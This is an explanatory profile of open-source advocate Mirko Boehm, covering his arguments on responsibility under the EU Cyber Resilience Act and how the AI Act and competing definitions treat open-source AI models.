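# Mirko Boehm on open-source AI and European AI regulation

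## Who Mirko Boehm is and how open-source software is made

Mirko Boehm (also spelled Böhm) is a German software developer, community organiser and researcher who speaks for open-source software in European policy debates. Open-source software is software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Since June 2023 Boehm has worked for Linux Foundation Europe, the European arm of a large non-profit that hosts open-source projects. He joined as Senior Director for Community Development, and Linux Foundation Europe still listed him under that title in November 2026.

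Two EU laws matter for his recent work. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity duties for products with digital elements sold in the EU. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets risk-based duties for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different systems. Boehm has campaigned on the CRA but commented only in passing on the AI Act.

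### Career

Boehm got involved in open source as a student in 1997. In *An Interview with Mirko Boehm* (Perlow, 2023), he recalls asking his tutors whether he could work on KDE instead of the set programming exercises, and being surprised when they agreed. KDE is a largely volunteer project that makes a desktop environment, meaning the windows, menus and basic applications that a Linux user sees. Boehm recalled that contributors in those days slept in sleeping bags in university lecture halls and that people laughed at "the hippies developing software for free".

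He later helped run the project as well as writing code for it. According to KDE's *Mirko Boehm*, a 2016 speaker biography, he spent several years on the board of KDE e.V., the registered association behind the project, wrote its statutes and organised two of its Akademy conferences. He has also been a German Air Force officer, though his biographies give no dates.

In 2014, re:publica's *Mirko Boehm*, written for a Berlin conference, introduced him as founding partner and chief executive of Endocode, a consultancy for companies with complex software projects. KDE's biography adds that Endocode was based in Berlin and employee-owned. By 2016 he also worked for the Open Invention Network, a group that buys patents and licenses them free of charge to everyone who joins. Members agree not to use patents against one another over a defined body of software, and Boehm was responsible for the technical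 side of that definition. This meant drawing a legal boundary around software that many people write and no single company owns, much as EU lawmakers later had to. His biographies also mention contributions to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, but don't describe his role there.

Boehm has also taught and done research at the Technical University of Berlin as a visiting lecturer. FOSS Backstage's *Mirko Boehm*, a conference biography from March 2026, lists a PhD in innovation economics but no year or university. The European Commission had the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS and Boehm study how open-source software interacts with the licensing of patents in technical standards. Blind and Bohm's *The Relationship Between Open Source Software and Standard Setting* is a report on open source and standardisation for the Commission's research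 centre. Boehm took part in the study as the Open Invention Network's representative, so he was advising the Commission while speaking for a party with a view on patents.

He also co-wrote a larger Commission study, *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues). The circle of people who study European open source and speak for it in Brussels is small. One of his co-authors, Paula Grzegorzewska, is now his colleague at Linux Foundation Europe, and another, Sachiko Muto, joined its advisory board in 2023.

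Before joining Linux Foundation Europe, Boehm worked in the car industry. He told Perlow that he spent a three-year break from open source as an engineering manager in a "massive automotive software project". He did not name the employer in the interview, but Sched's *Mirko Boehm*, a 2021 conference biography, lists him as Open Source Ambassador at MBition/Daimler, presumably the same job. MBition writes dashboard software for Mercedes-Benz cars. Boehm has therefore worked at both ends of the software supply chain that the CRA regulates, in a volunteer project that gives code away and in a company that uses such code in products it sells.

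### From a volunteer library to a car

Boehm's code for KDE includes ThreadWeaver, a library (ready-made code that other programs can use) that helps a program do several things at once. A photo viewer, for example, has to load hundreds of pictures and make a thumbnail of each without freezing the window. With ThreadWeaver, the programmer describes each piece of work as a job and states which jobs must wait for which others, and the library spreads them over the processor. In the abstract for a talk on the library, Boehm (2016) called it "stable and widely used".

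Wikipedia lists *ThreadWeaver*'s licence as the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Anyone may use the library for any purpose, read and change its source code, and pass it on. A company that ships a changed version must make that version's source available on the same terms, but it can keep the rest of its own program secret. Like open-source licences generally, the LGPL disclaims any warranty.

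KDE, which develops and releases ThreadWeaver, is "upstream". Everyone who builds the library into something else is "downstream", including the photo viewer's developer, a company that bundles KDE software with an operating system, a supplier of dashboard software, and a carmaker. The terms are relative, so a dashboard supplier is downstream of KDE and upstream of the carmaker. A modern product may draw on hundreds of upstream projects whose maintainers don't know the product exists.

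Suppose the dashboard supplier finds a bug in ThreadWeaver. The quick option is to fix its private copy and tell no one. But KDE keeps publishing new versions (one came out in April 2026), and the supplier then has to add its fix to each one or keep using an ageing copy. Developers call such a separately maintained copy a fork. The supplier can instead send the fix upstream to KDE, whose maintainers review it and, if they accept it, include it in the next release for everyone. Boehm told Perlow that he still has to explain why in-house forks are bad and why contributing is in a company's own interest.

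The last step, into a product on sale, has a real example. Brown (2023), in *MBition Becomes KDE's Newest Patron*, reported that MBition relies on KDE's technology for its products, contributes to KDE and had begun to sponsor KDE e.V. Brown does not mention ThreadWeaver, and it may not be in any Mercedes. If it is, the volunteers who wrote it have no contract with the driver and no say in how the supplier connected it to the rest of the car. The carmaker chose the parts, tested the whole car and was paid for it. A flaw in the library could still let an attacker in, and somebody would have to fix it. In June 2023, Boehm held that downstream users are responsible for how they apply free software in products and for making it meet legal requirements. He has defended that view throughout the argument over the CRA.

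Open-source projects use foundations because a loose group of volunteers cannot easily own a trademark, hold money or sign a contract. KDE e.V. does these things for KDE. Larger foundations do them for many projects and also offer neutrality. Paula Grzegorzewska (2026) made the case for neutrality in *Linux Foundation Europe’s response to the European Commission’s public consultation*. She argued that when one company controls a project, it can change the licence or lock its users in, and a foreign buyer can take it over. Under a neutral host, competitors can work on the same code without any of them owning it. Her argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also promotes the service her employer provides.

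### Linux Foundation Europe and its interests

Boehm's employer, Linux Foundation Europe, launched in September 2022. It describes itself as an independent legal entity, a private foundation under Belgian law with its seat in Brussels. By February 2026 it had almost 200 members and hosted seven projects, according to *A New Chapter for Linux Foundation Europe Leadership* (Columbro, 2026). Gabriele Columbro was then handing over as general manager to Thierry Carrez, who is also vice-chair of the Open Source Initiative.

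Members pay for it, and most of the paying members are companies. In an undated membership brochure Linux Foundation Europe sets the following yearly dues:

| Tier | Yearly dues | Briefings from the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | €500,000 | Quarterly |
| Gold | €100,000 | Yearly |
| Silver | €5,000 to €20,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate (non-profit, academic and government bodies) | Free | None |

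Organisations that already belong to the global Linux Foundation join the European one at no extra cost, so some of the money presumably comes through the parent. Companies also advise the European foundation. Linux Foundation Europe (2023) announced its first advisory board a month before Boehm started, and the twenty advisers included people from Bosch, SAP, Ericsson, Nokia and Orange. Their tasks included guidance on how to respond to new legislation, such as the CRA and the AI Act.

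The organisation has a direct stake in the CRA because the final law has a category for bodies like it, the "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial activities. Several of the companies on the advisory board sell products with software in them, and the law treats whoever markets such a product under its own name as its manufacturer. Boehm's position that the seller should carry the main burden therefore spares his employer that burden and leaves it with companies like those that advise it. It seems unlikely, then, that he is simply arguing for what the members want. But those companies would have had manufacturers' duties under any version of the law, and they too depend on upstream projects that regulation might discourage.

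The Linux Foundation's stake in AI law is less direct. It hosts AI tools, so it has reason to care how the law treats people who share AI components openly. Grzegorzewska's submission lists PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and training neural networks, and MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools and data, among the foundation's projects. She suggested AI frameworks and tooling, "not just models", as a possible priority for the EU.

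Boehm is paid by an interested organisation to put its case to lawmakers, among other duties, and in ordinary usage that is at least part of what a lobbyist does, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong. According to Linux Foundation Europe (2026), he was one of four people who represented it at a breakfast in the European Parliament in January 2026 about a proposed EU fund for open-source infrastructure. Techzine's *Regulations are no fun, but uncertainty is even less so*, based on a conversation with him in Vienna in 2024, says that one could "somewhat unkindly" call him a lobbyist. It also notes his awkward position, promoting open source to policymakers on behalf of developers who mostly want policymakers to leave them alone. Columbro rejected the label for foundations in general, telling the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that they are not lobbying organisations and have no lobbyists,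 and that policymakers at first had nobody to talk to because open source has no single voice. Yet two months later he praised his team's "relentless work across Brussels and virtually every European capital".

### A third sector

Boehm gave the fullest statement of his general outlook in the interview with Perlow, which his new employer published on 14 June 2023 to introduce him. The questions were friendly. Boehm's central idea was that open source is "its own sector next to public and private enterprises", with its own governance norms and culture. He said regulators used to balance two parties, the state and private business, but now have to balance three, including open source, which makes questions like product liability and cybersecurity much harder to settle.

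The third corner may not seem very separate from the second, since Boehm himself said in the interview that people now make most contributions in their day jobs, and companies pay most of the dues at his own foundation. The sector must therefore differ in how people make decisions and who may use the result, rather than in who pays. A carmaker's employee who sends a repair to KDE, for example, has to accept its maintainers' decisions, and her employer gets no more rights in the outcome than anyone else. Boehm thought the law did not yet reflect this. He said that contributors look after a shared product together and "we still interpret" that stewardship through traditional copyright, but he left open what should replace it.

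Boehm expected regulators to pay more attention to open source as it became more important for public infrastructure and cybersecurity. He did not conclude that the third sector should be exempt from regulation, and he warned that the community could not expect regulators to leave it "untouched forever". He advised offering them guidance and dialogue. That November, Boehm (2023) made the point more bluntly in *European regulators cast their eyes on maturing OSS communities*, his slides for an open-source audience in South Tyrol. He wrote that open-source communities "require careful regulation" and added the line about great power and great responsibility.

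Near the end of the interview, Boehm said that data, hardware, training and infrastructure complement code in digital products. He hoped that open-source software would become the means to "ensure we understand how data models and infrastructure operate", and called this the area of highest uncertainty. He did not mention AI anywhere in the interview. He may have been expressing a hope for transparent AI, since developers train AI models on data, but "data model" is also an older computing term for a description of how a database or program organises its information, and "training" could just as well refer to courses for people.

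### What he has written and said

Boehm's public work is wide-ranging and spread across several places. The Linux Foundation's *Articles by Mirko Boehm* page holds a single post, on whether the CRA would help European technology companies compete. His reference list for an October 2023 talk, Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Auswirkungen des CRA auf die europaeische Wirtschaft* (2023), includes another post, which he wrote with Ashwin Ramaswami to explain the law to developers. He also took part in a CRA webinar that the Linux Foundation (2024) recorded in April 2024. An older blog on KDE's site, under the name Mirko (2011), has posts about free-software politics and conference planning. His research includes the studies for the Commission and a paper on how volunteer projects come to have rules, *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities*. More recently he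 has turned to digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or organisation to control and adapt the technology it depends on, and to explaining open source to officials, in an article for the Geneva Dialogue that Linux Foundation Europe (2026) recommended in its February newsletter.

Very little of this concerns AI. The November 2023 slides list AI as one of six EU files, alongside product liability, patents, data, electronic identity and the CRA, and Boehm chose to discuss the CRA. His keynote abstract, *The maturing OSS community draws European regulators' attention*, lists AI applications last among four areas that the EU was regulating. His most direct comment on AI is a few sentences to Techzine about how unclear he found the AI Act. Linux Foundation Europe has said more about AI than he has, but the 2026 submission that mentions AI tooling is Grzegorzewska's.

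## Who is responsible for open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission proposed the CRA in September 2022. Recital 10 of the *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) exempted only open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Charging for a product or for technical support could count as commercial activity. Many open-source developers write code for an employer or sell services around it, so the draft could have given them much the same duties as a company that sells routers.

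A year later, with the law still under negotiation, Boehm (2023) argued in *Will the Cyber Resilience Act help the European ICT sector compete?* that the draft put responsibility in the wrong place. He objected that it did not distinguish developing software in a shared upstream project from putting a product on the market. He did support the draft's aims, and thought the security of digital products was generally bad.

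### Why Boehm held the product maker responsible

Boehm compared upstream code in the software supply chain to raw materials, because a general-purpose library suits many applications and its developers have not tailored it to any of them. A consumer product, by contrast, has a specific use, which the manufacturer promises and the buyer pays for. He warned that under the draft, someone who wrote a module for toys might be held responsible for its flaws when someone uses it in a nuclear power plant.

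Boehm's next premise was that a product's behaviour depends on its hardware and configuration as well as its code. He concluded that a flaw becomes a vulnerability only when a particular running system exposes it, and that developers need that system to reproduce the problem and test the fix. Upstream developers often don't have it, because the same component may run in trivial gadgets and in satellites, and manufacturers can keep their hardware designs secret.

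This is true of some flaws but too strong as a general rule. If an attacker can take over a program by sending its image library a malformed picture, nearly every program that uses the library to open strangers' pictures is at risk, and the library's maintainers can probably reproduce the bug on a laptop. Boehm's premise shows that upstream developers cannot vouch for every product that contains their code, but they may still be able to make the code itself safer.

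The third premise is that the manufacturer chooses a product's components, knows what the product is for, and can pay suppliers for guarantees. Upstream projects give no warranty and mostly don't know who their users are. Boehm therefore wanted the last manufacturer before the consumer to be responsible for the whole product, including its free components. This seems the soundest part of the argument, and it holds even if the technical premise is overstated. A company that doesn't trust a free library can test it, pay someone to maintain it, or choose another.

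Boehm also objected to limiting the draft's exemption to non-commercial development. Developers write the vast majority of open-source software in their day jobs, he said, so the exemption would miss most of it. In his view, legal duties should depend on what someone is doing, regardless of who they are. An engineer can work on a product in the morning and contribute to a shared project in the afternoon, and only the product work should bring a manufacturer's duties.

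Boehm proposed a "litmus test" to separate a release from a paid service. If a consumer can use, modify and redistribute the software without dealing with the business behind it, the release and the service are separate activities, and only the service is commercial. He noted that all accepted open-source licences pass this test, so a company could publish its main product under such a licence, promote it under its own brand, earn its income from support contracts and still have no duties for the code.

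### The case for upstream duties

The main reason to regulate upstream is efficiency. If five hundred manufacturers use the same library, one fix at the source can protect all their customers, while five hundred separate reviews would repeat the same work. The library's maintainers also presumably know it better than a manufacturer that downloaded it.

Boehm disputed the last point. He replied that contributions end up in upstream projects, but almost all the developers work downstream and find problems while building products. His example was graphics drivers, the software that lets Linux control a graphics chip. The best developers of these drivers work for the chip companies rather than the Linux Foundation, and they can see hardware specifications that the open-source community can't.

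Boehm's example is favourable to his case because a graphics driver depends on secret details of a particular chip. A library like ThreadWeaver does not, and its own maintainers may well understand it best. Boehm gave no figures for "almost all". Even in his example, somebody upstream has to receive, review and release the chip company's fix, so it makes sense to expect an important project to have a process for this.

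Boehm also argued against the idea that foundations are rich enough to employ security teams. The Linux Foundation's budget for 2022 was $243.57 million, and it spent over 90% of that on supporting more than 950 projects. Boehm put the average at just over $250,000 per project, enough for a community manager and a couple of meetups. Dividing the whole budget by 950 gives about $256,000 per project, while dividing 90% of it gives about $231,000.

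Funding is spread too unevenly for the average to be very informative. By Boehm's own account, many projects have no funding at all, and donors give money for particular projects, so the foundation can't move it to wherever a security problem appears. The typical project therefore probably has much less money than the average, which supports his argument. But some projects must then have much more, and those might well be able to pay for security staff. The budget also leaves out the wages of engineers whose employers let them contribute. His figures are a good argument against giving every project the same duties, but a weaker argument against giving any duties to the best-funded projects.

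The Open Source Initiative's *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* made a similar point about capacity, warning that even the larger foundations would have to hire a new operating unit to comply. It also opposed a blanket exemption, because companies could then escape the law by calling their products open source, a risk that Boehm's litmus test doesn't address.

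In his title, Boehm asked whether the law would help European companies compete, and he thought the draft would hurt them. A foreign company would have to comply only when its product entered the EU, while European companies would face the rules at every stage of their supply chains. Small projects might withdraw from Europe, leaving users to get open-source software through commercial intermediaries, mostly based outside Europe. Lawmakers then changed the draft, so nobody can test these forecasts. He was more cautious in his slides that November, answering "We don't know" when asking whether EU rules would spread through open source as they have through other markets.

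### How the final law divides responsibility

Negotiators reached a deal on the Act at the end of November 2023. OpenForum Europe (2023) welcomed a clarification that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it. Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, an open-source developer and early critic of the draft, updated his post *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* to say that the final text was addressing his concerns.

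The first of Boehm's two demands had been that duties should follow the supply chain, with each manufacturer responsible for the intended use of its product, "not less, but also not more". The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes close to this. Article 3(13) defines a manufacturer as a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including open-source components that nobody has placed on the market. They might check whether a component gets regular security updates, look it up in a vulnerability database or run extra tests.

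The law requires more of manufacturers than Boehm did in two respects. Their risk assessment has to cover "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as the intended purpose. And under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell its maintainers, deal with the problem and share any fix it has written. If a company that makes digital photo frames finds a security flaw in ThreadWeaver, for example, it must report the flaw to KDE, repair its frames and send KDE any code it wrote to fix the problem. (For cars, separate vehicle rules replace the CRA's security requirements.) Boehm had long told companies that contributing fixes was in their own interest, and for security flaws it will be a legal duty.

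His second demand was that releasing open-source software should never create obligations "towards potentially unknown and anonymous users". For most people who release code, he got what he wanted. But organisations that support important projects are now stewards, with duties of their own:

| | Manufacturer | Open-source software steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Must meet the essential requirements and assess conformity (Articles 13 and 32) | Must document a policy that fosters secure development (Article 24(1)) |
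| Vulnerabilities | Must handle them throughout the support period, normally at least five years (Article 13(8)) | Must foster effective handling by the project's developers (Article 24(1)) |
| Reporting | Must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Article 14) | Must report exploited vulnerabilities so far as it is involved in development, and severe incidents affecting development systems it provides (Article 24(3)) |
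| Authorities | Must supply documentation and correct, withdraw or recall faulty products (Article 13) | Must cooperate, supply its policy and correct its own failings (Articles 24(2) and 52(3)) |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (Article 64(2)) | None (Article 64(10)) |

This is arguably still consistent with Boehm's wording, because stewards owe most of these duties to authorities rather than users, and the duties arise from providing sustained support rather than from releasing code. But if a severe incident affects the systems a steward provides for development, the steward must also inform affected users, so it has an obligation to people it may not know.

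As published in November 2024, Article 64(10) exempts stewards from the fines in "paragraphs 3 to 9", but the highest fine is in paragraph 2. A literal reading might therefore leave stewards open to that fine for failing to report. This is more likely a drafting error, because the clause covers "any infringement" by stewards. It also exempts small manufacturers that miss the first reporting deadline, which would be pointless unless the exemption reached paragraph 2.

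### The commercial test survived

Techzine reported in 2024 that Boehm was "secretly a bit proud" of having influenced the law's wording. He told the magazine that by speaking of manufacturers and stewards, lawmakers had done away with an improper distinction between commercial companies and makers of open-source software. He was right that the final law no longer treats the two as opposites, but it keeps the test of commercial activity. Under Article 3(22), a product is available on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and the European Commission confirms that open-source software is in scope only on that condition. Boehm (2024) acknowledged this in the abstract for a March talk, *EU cybersecurity regulation and Open Source governance*, where he wrote that non-commercial development was excluded and asked where the line ran between an incorporated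 community and an open-source business.

The interview also describes "manufacturers" as creators of software, which is misleading. A volunteer who writes code is not a manufacturer unless she also markets a product under her own name, and a company can be one without writing any code if it has the product made. It is also hard to say how much credit Boehm deserves for the wording, since many groups were pressing for similar changes. Six months before his post, GitHub (2023) had proposed that technical support, consulting and sponsorship should not count as products. Two days after the post, APELL, an association of open-source businesses, accepted in *Europe’s Open Source Industry’s Statement on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that profit-making software providers bear responsibility for security.

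The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to a lone volunteer who contributes to somebody else's project. If she publishes her own library and makes no money from it, she isn't supplying it commercially, and she can't be a steward because only legal persons can. In *The impact of the CRA on the European ICT sector*, Boehm (2023) read the draft act as treating anything beyond occasional donations as a sign of commercial activity. The final recitals are more lenient and allow donations accepted without a profit motive, but donations that exceed a project's costs may still indicate commercial activity. The recitals don't specify whether a maintainer's own living expenses are a cost.

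Non-profit foundations were in a worse position under the draft, and Boehm told them in his slides that they would likely have to comply. Now their development work is not commercial as long as all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. A foundation may still be a steward if the software it supports is intended for commercial activities. Under the recitals, this includes software that manufacturers regularly contribute to or help pay for. KDE e.V. would therefore probably be a steward for at least some of KDE's software, given MBition's contributions and sponsorship.

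The hardest case is a company that gives its code away and sells support for it. Boehm's test would leave the code outside the law. The final recitals still list charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, unless the price only recovers costs, so a company that profits from support could be treated as a manufacturer. But Sorena, a compliance vendor, summarises the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 in terms very close to Boehm's. According to that summary, selling support separately doesn't by itself place software on the market if anyone can download the software freely, but an edition available only under a paid arrangement is on the market. A company offering both might then be a manufacturer for the paid edition and a steward for the free one. The Commission adopted its guidance on 27 July 2026, but as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes,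 it isn't legally binding, so a court could still decide differently.

### From "forget exceptions" to compliance

Shortly before the political deal, Boehm told an open-source audience in South Tyrol, under the heading "Forget exceptions", that open source had become an integral part of the technology industry and was unlikely to stay unregulated. He said the community should therefore work out principles that suited the whole industry. In his September post, he had similarly called the draft's exceptions "blurry" and asked for a better rule. But his emphasis had shifted, and he now told essential projects to expect pressure to maintain their code professionally and respond to vulnerabilities. He also foresaw that regulators might give "open source stewards" a formal role.

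He also said that anyone who relies on an open-source component should always do what is needed to keep it viable. The final law requires less of manufacturers, who have to share the fixes they write but don't have to pay for maintenance when nothing is broken.

Once the law was in force, Boehm turned to helping people comply with it. In January 2025 his employer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation initiative, began a joint project to write security specifications, guidance and compliance tools. In the announcement by Linux Foundation Europe (2025), Boehm described the organisation as the steward of some of the world's most critical projects and said it felt a responsibility to "reduce friction" for maintainers and manufacturers. In *Implementing the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, Boehm (2025) promised an analysis of the gaps between what leading projects already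 did and what the law required. He expected that manufacturers and upstream communities would have to work together more closely, whereas in 2023 he had described a one-sided transaction.

Some people in open source welcome the law. In the same announcement, Rebecca Rumbul of the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, called it an opportunity to build good security practices into open-source work. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, also welcomed it and agreed with Boehm that the duties belong to commercial entities, not upstream maintainers. These are leaders of organisations quoted in a press release for a compliance project, so they may not speak for the average maintainer.

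Many developers seem not to have followed the debate. In the 2024 survey that Boehm discussed with Techzine, more than half of respondents had no idea how legislation such as the CRA would affect their operations, although he found the law "really understandable". *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an OpenSSF warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the law and unready for it. The surveys asked about different things, so the two figures don't show that awareness fell, but ignorance was clearly still common three months before the first deadline.

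Since that deadline passed on 11 September 2026, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the duties extend to products already on the market. In 2023 Boehm worried that such reports might force disclosure before a fix was ready, though he didn't think this would break the law. Article 16 now lets national cybersecurity teams delay passing on sensitive reports. In *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026), Thompson, of the software company Crab Nebula, found the new duty "not too bad".

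It is less clear whether stewards must report yet. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers them alongside manufacturers and gives them no later start date. But the September 2026 start date covers only Article 14, and the clause that extends reporting to stewards is in Article 24, which does not apply until 11 December 2027. On a literal reading, stewards do not have to report until then. OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* advises them to use the time to decide which legal entity is responsible for each project, publish a security policy and name a contact for the authorities.

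Manufacturers have more to do before that date and still lack some of the tools. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, noted in September that the EU had not yet published any harmonised standards, which would give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. There was also no security attestation scheme for open-source software. Article 25 allows the Commission to create one, which could let manufacturers pay for a single assessment of a shared component instead of each checking it separately.

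## What counts as open-source AI and how the AI Act treats it

In September 2024, seven weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Boehm told Techzine that he found the Cyber Resilience Act understandable but couldn't say the same of the AI Act. He thought it still contained many ambiguities, especially since nobody yet knew what AI could do. These were "not good for the development climate", he said, because people might build something and later have to scrap it or change it completely. Developers had raised the same worry in interviews for a report he co-wrote on open source in Europe. Techzine did not report which provisions he had in mind.

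The same report found "strong disagreement" in the community over the definition of open-source AI. In its survey, 43% of respondents thought AI applications benefit greatly from an open-source approach because it makes them transparent. The disagreement was about what a developer has to release for a model to count as open, and the model's transparency depends on that.

A month after the interview, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Boehm does not appear to have taken a public position on it. Some of his Linux Foundation colleagues helped write a different scheme, the Model Openness Framework (MOF), but their involvement doesn't show what he thinks of the MOF or the OSAID.

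### Why the software definition does not carry over

Open-source licences for ordinary software depend on access to the source code, the form in which a programmer would choose to change a program. Someone who wants the ThreadWeaver library to run its jobs in a different order can edit a few lines of the source and rebuild it, because she has everything its developers had.

Developers make an AI model by writing training code and running it on a very large collection of data. The computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. A much shorter program then uses the weights to answer questions. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads source code, or point to the line that makes a model prefer one job applicant to another.

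In slides explaining the OSAID, the OSPO Alliance (2025) asked what the preferred form for modifying an AI system is. One answer is the weights, because most people who adapt a model fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples), which requires the weights but not the original data. The other is the original data, because if a model has learned from old hiring records to discriminate, a developer may have to find and remove those records and train the model again.

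The argument became heated on the Open Source Initiative's forum. In a thread on *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, one critic reported a straw poll in which every vote so far had gone to the data rather than the model. A poll of people already arguing on a forum is weak evidence of what most practitioners do. Both sides seem to be right, but about different jobs. Weights are enough to change a model's tone or teach it a new subject, but not to audit what it learned or rebuild it.

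### Three tests of openness

The OSAID is a pass-or-fail test. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to make this practical the developer must release three things:

- the weights, under terms approved by the Open Source Initiative
- the complete source code for training and running the system, under an approved licence
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

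The data information has to cover all the data the developer used, including data the developer can't share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and list where others can get any data that is public or for sale. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

Critics object that a description cannot replace the data, because outsiders cannot check that it is accurate and a "substantially equivalent" system may still differ from the original in the respect that matters. Defenders reply that the law often lets people train on data they may not republish, such as medical records, so a rule requiring all the data would shut open-source AI out of medicine. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives another example, a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the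 recordings with the communities that gave them. These are good reasons not to require all the data, but they don't give outsiders a way to check the description. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* attributes many misconceptions to a poor understanding of AI, but this doesn't resolve the critics' point about verification, which doesn't depend on misunderstanding AI.

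The Open Source Initiative's definition is hard to meet even though it doesn't require releasing the training data itself. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about data that the definition asks for. Two smaller research models, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, did pass when the Open Source Initiative tested drafts of the definition. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) describes the definition's clear stance on what is not open-source AI as its main value, and Mozilla's finding supports that view.

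The MOF grades models instead of passing or failing them. It has three cumulative classes:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short standard descriptions of the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
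| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate versions of the weights and a research paper |

Each component needs a suitable open licence, so a developer can't qualify for a class by publishing weights under restrictive terms. One objection is that a Class III developer can still advertise an "open model" while keeping the training code and data secret, a form of what critics call open-washing. Supporters of grading can reply that a single pass mark has problems too. In another forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a researcher who preferred several dimensions of openness predicted that companies would respond to a strict definition by trying to dilute it or by switching to vaguer words such as "open". With a grade, users can at least see what is missing, provided they know that Class I is the highest class.

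Under the AI Act, whether AI counts as open source depends mostly on its licence. Recital 102 requires that users be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the software, data or model, though the licence may require them to credit the provider and keep comparable terms. For general-purpose models, Article 53(2) also requires the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage to be public. The developer can keep the training code and data secret.

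A company can therefore get legal relief for an "open-source" model that would fail the OSAID. Lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 104 that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so the Act still requires a public summary of it. But the Act is stricter than the OSAID in one respect, because it withholds the relief from models that make money. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, finds that the Act's wording reflects a narrow interpretation of open source.

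### What the exemptions are worth

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is what someone builds around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

Article 2(12) exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited by Article 5, or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. A program for ranking job applicants is high-risk, for example, and under Article 50 a chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, noted that this leaves only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters. He concluded that the exemption is not relevant to these systems because they have no obligations under the Act anyway.

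Article 53(2) gives open-source providers a more useful exemption. Providers of general-purpose models normally have four duties: to keep technical documentation, to give information to companies that build on the model, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two. Under Article 54(6), an open-source provider outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative inside it.

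Providers of models with systemic risk get none of this relief, however open the release. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, the total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. Apertus, the Swiss public model that Mozilla praises for releasing its weights, data and training code, has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This gives roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. A model with 120 billion weights trained on the same text would exceed the threshold, and its provider would have to test it against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

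Monetised releases lose the exemptions too. Recital 103 counts paid technical support as a way of monetising a component, but not merely uploading the component to an open repository. A literal reading would exclude companies that earn their income from support contracts. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are more generous and let a provider sell optional services alongside a model if everyone can use the full model for free. Boehm wanted the CRA to make a similar distinction between a free release and the paid service around it, but nothing suggests that he was involved in the guidelines.

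The guidelines also rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to buy a separate licence. They allow some narrow restrictions on uses that would endanger public safety or fundamental rights. The OSAID allows no such restrictions, so a model whose licence forbids building weapons, for example, might count as open source for the Commission but not for the Open Source Initiative.

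That conflict had already come up in the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply. Early drafts required providers to prohibit certain uses. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the Open Source Initiative pointed out that developers would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. The third draft, in March 2025, dropped the requirement and let providers answer "none exists" when asked about a use policy. OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025) welcomed that draft for fixing two problems that would have kept open-source projects from using the Code. Developers who had prepared for the earlier drafts would have wasted some of their work, the kind of harm Boehm described.

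### Has the law become clearer?

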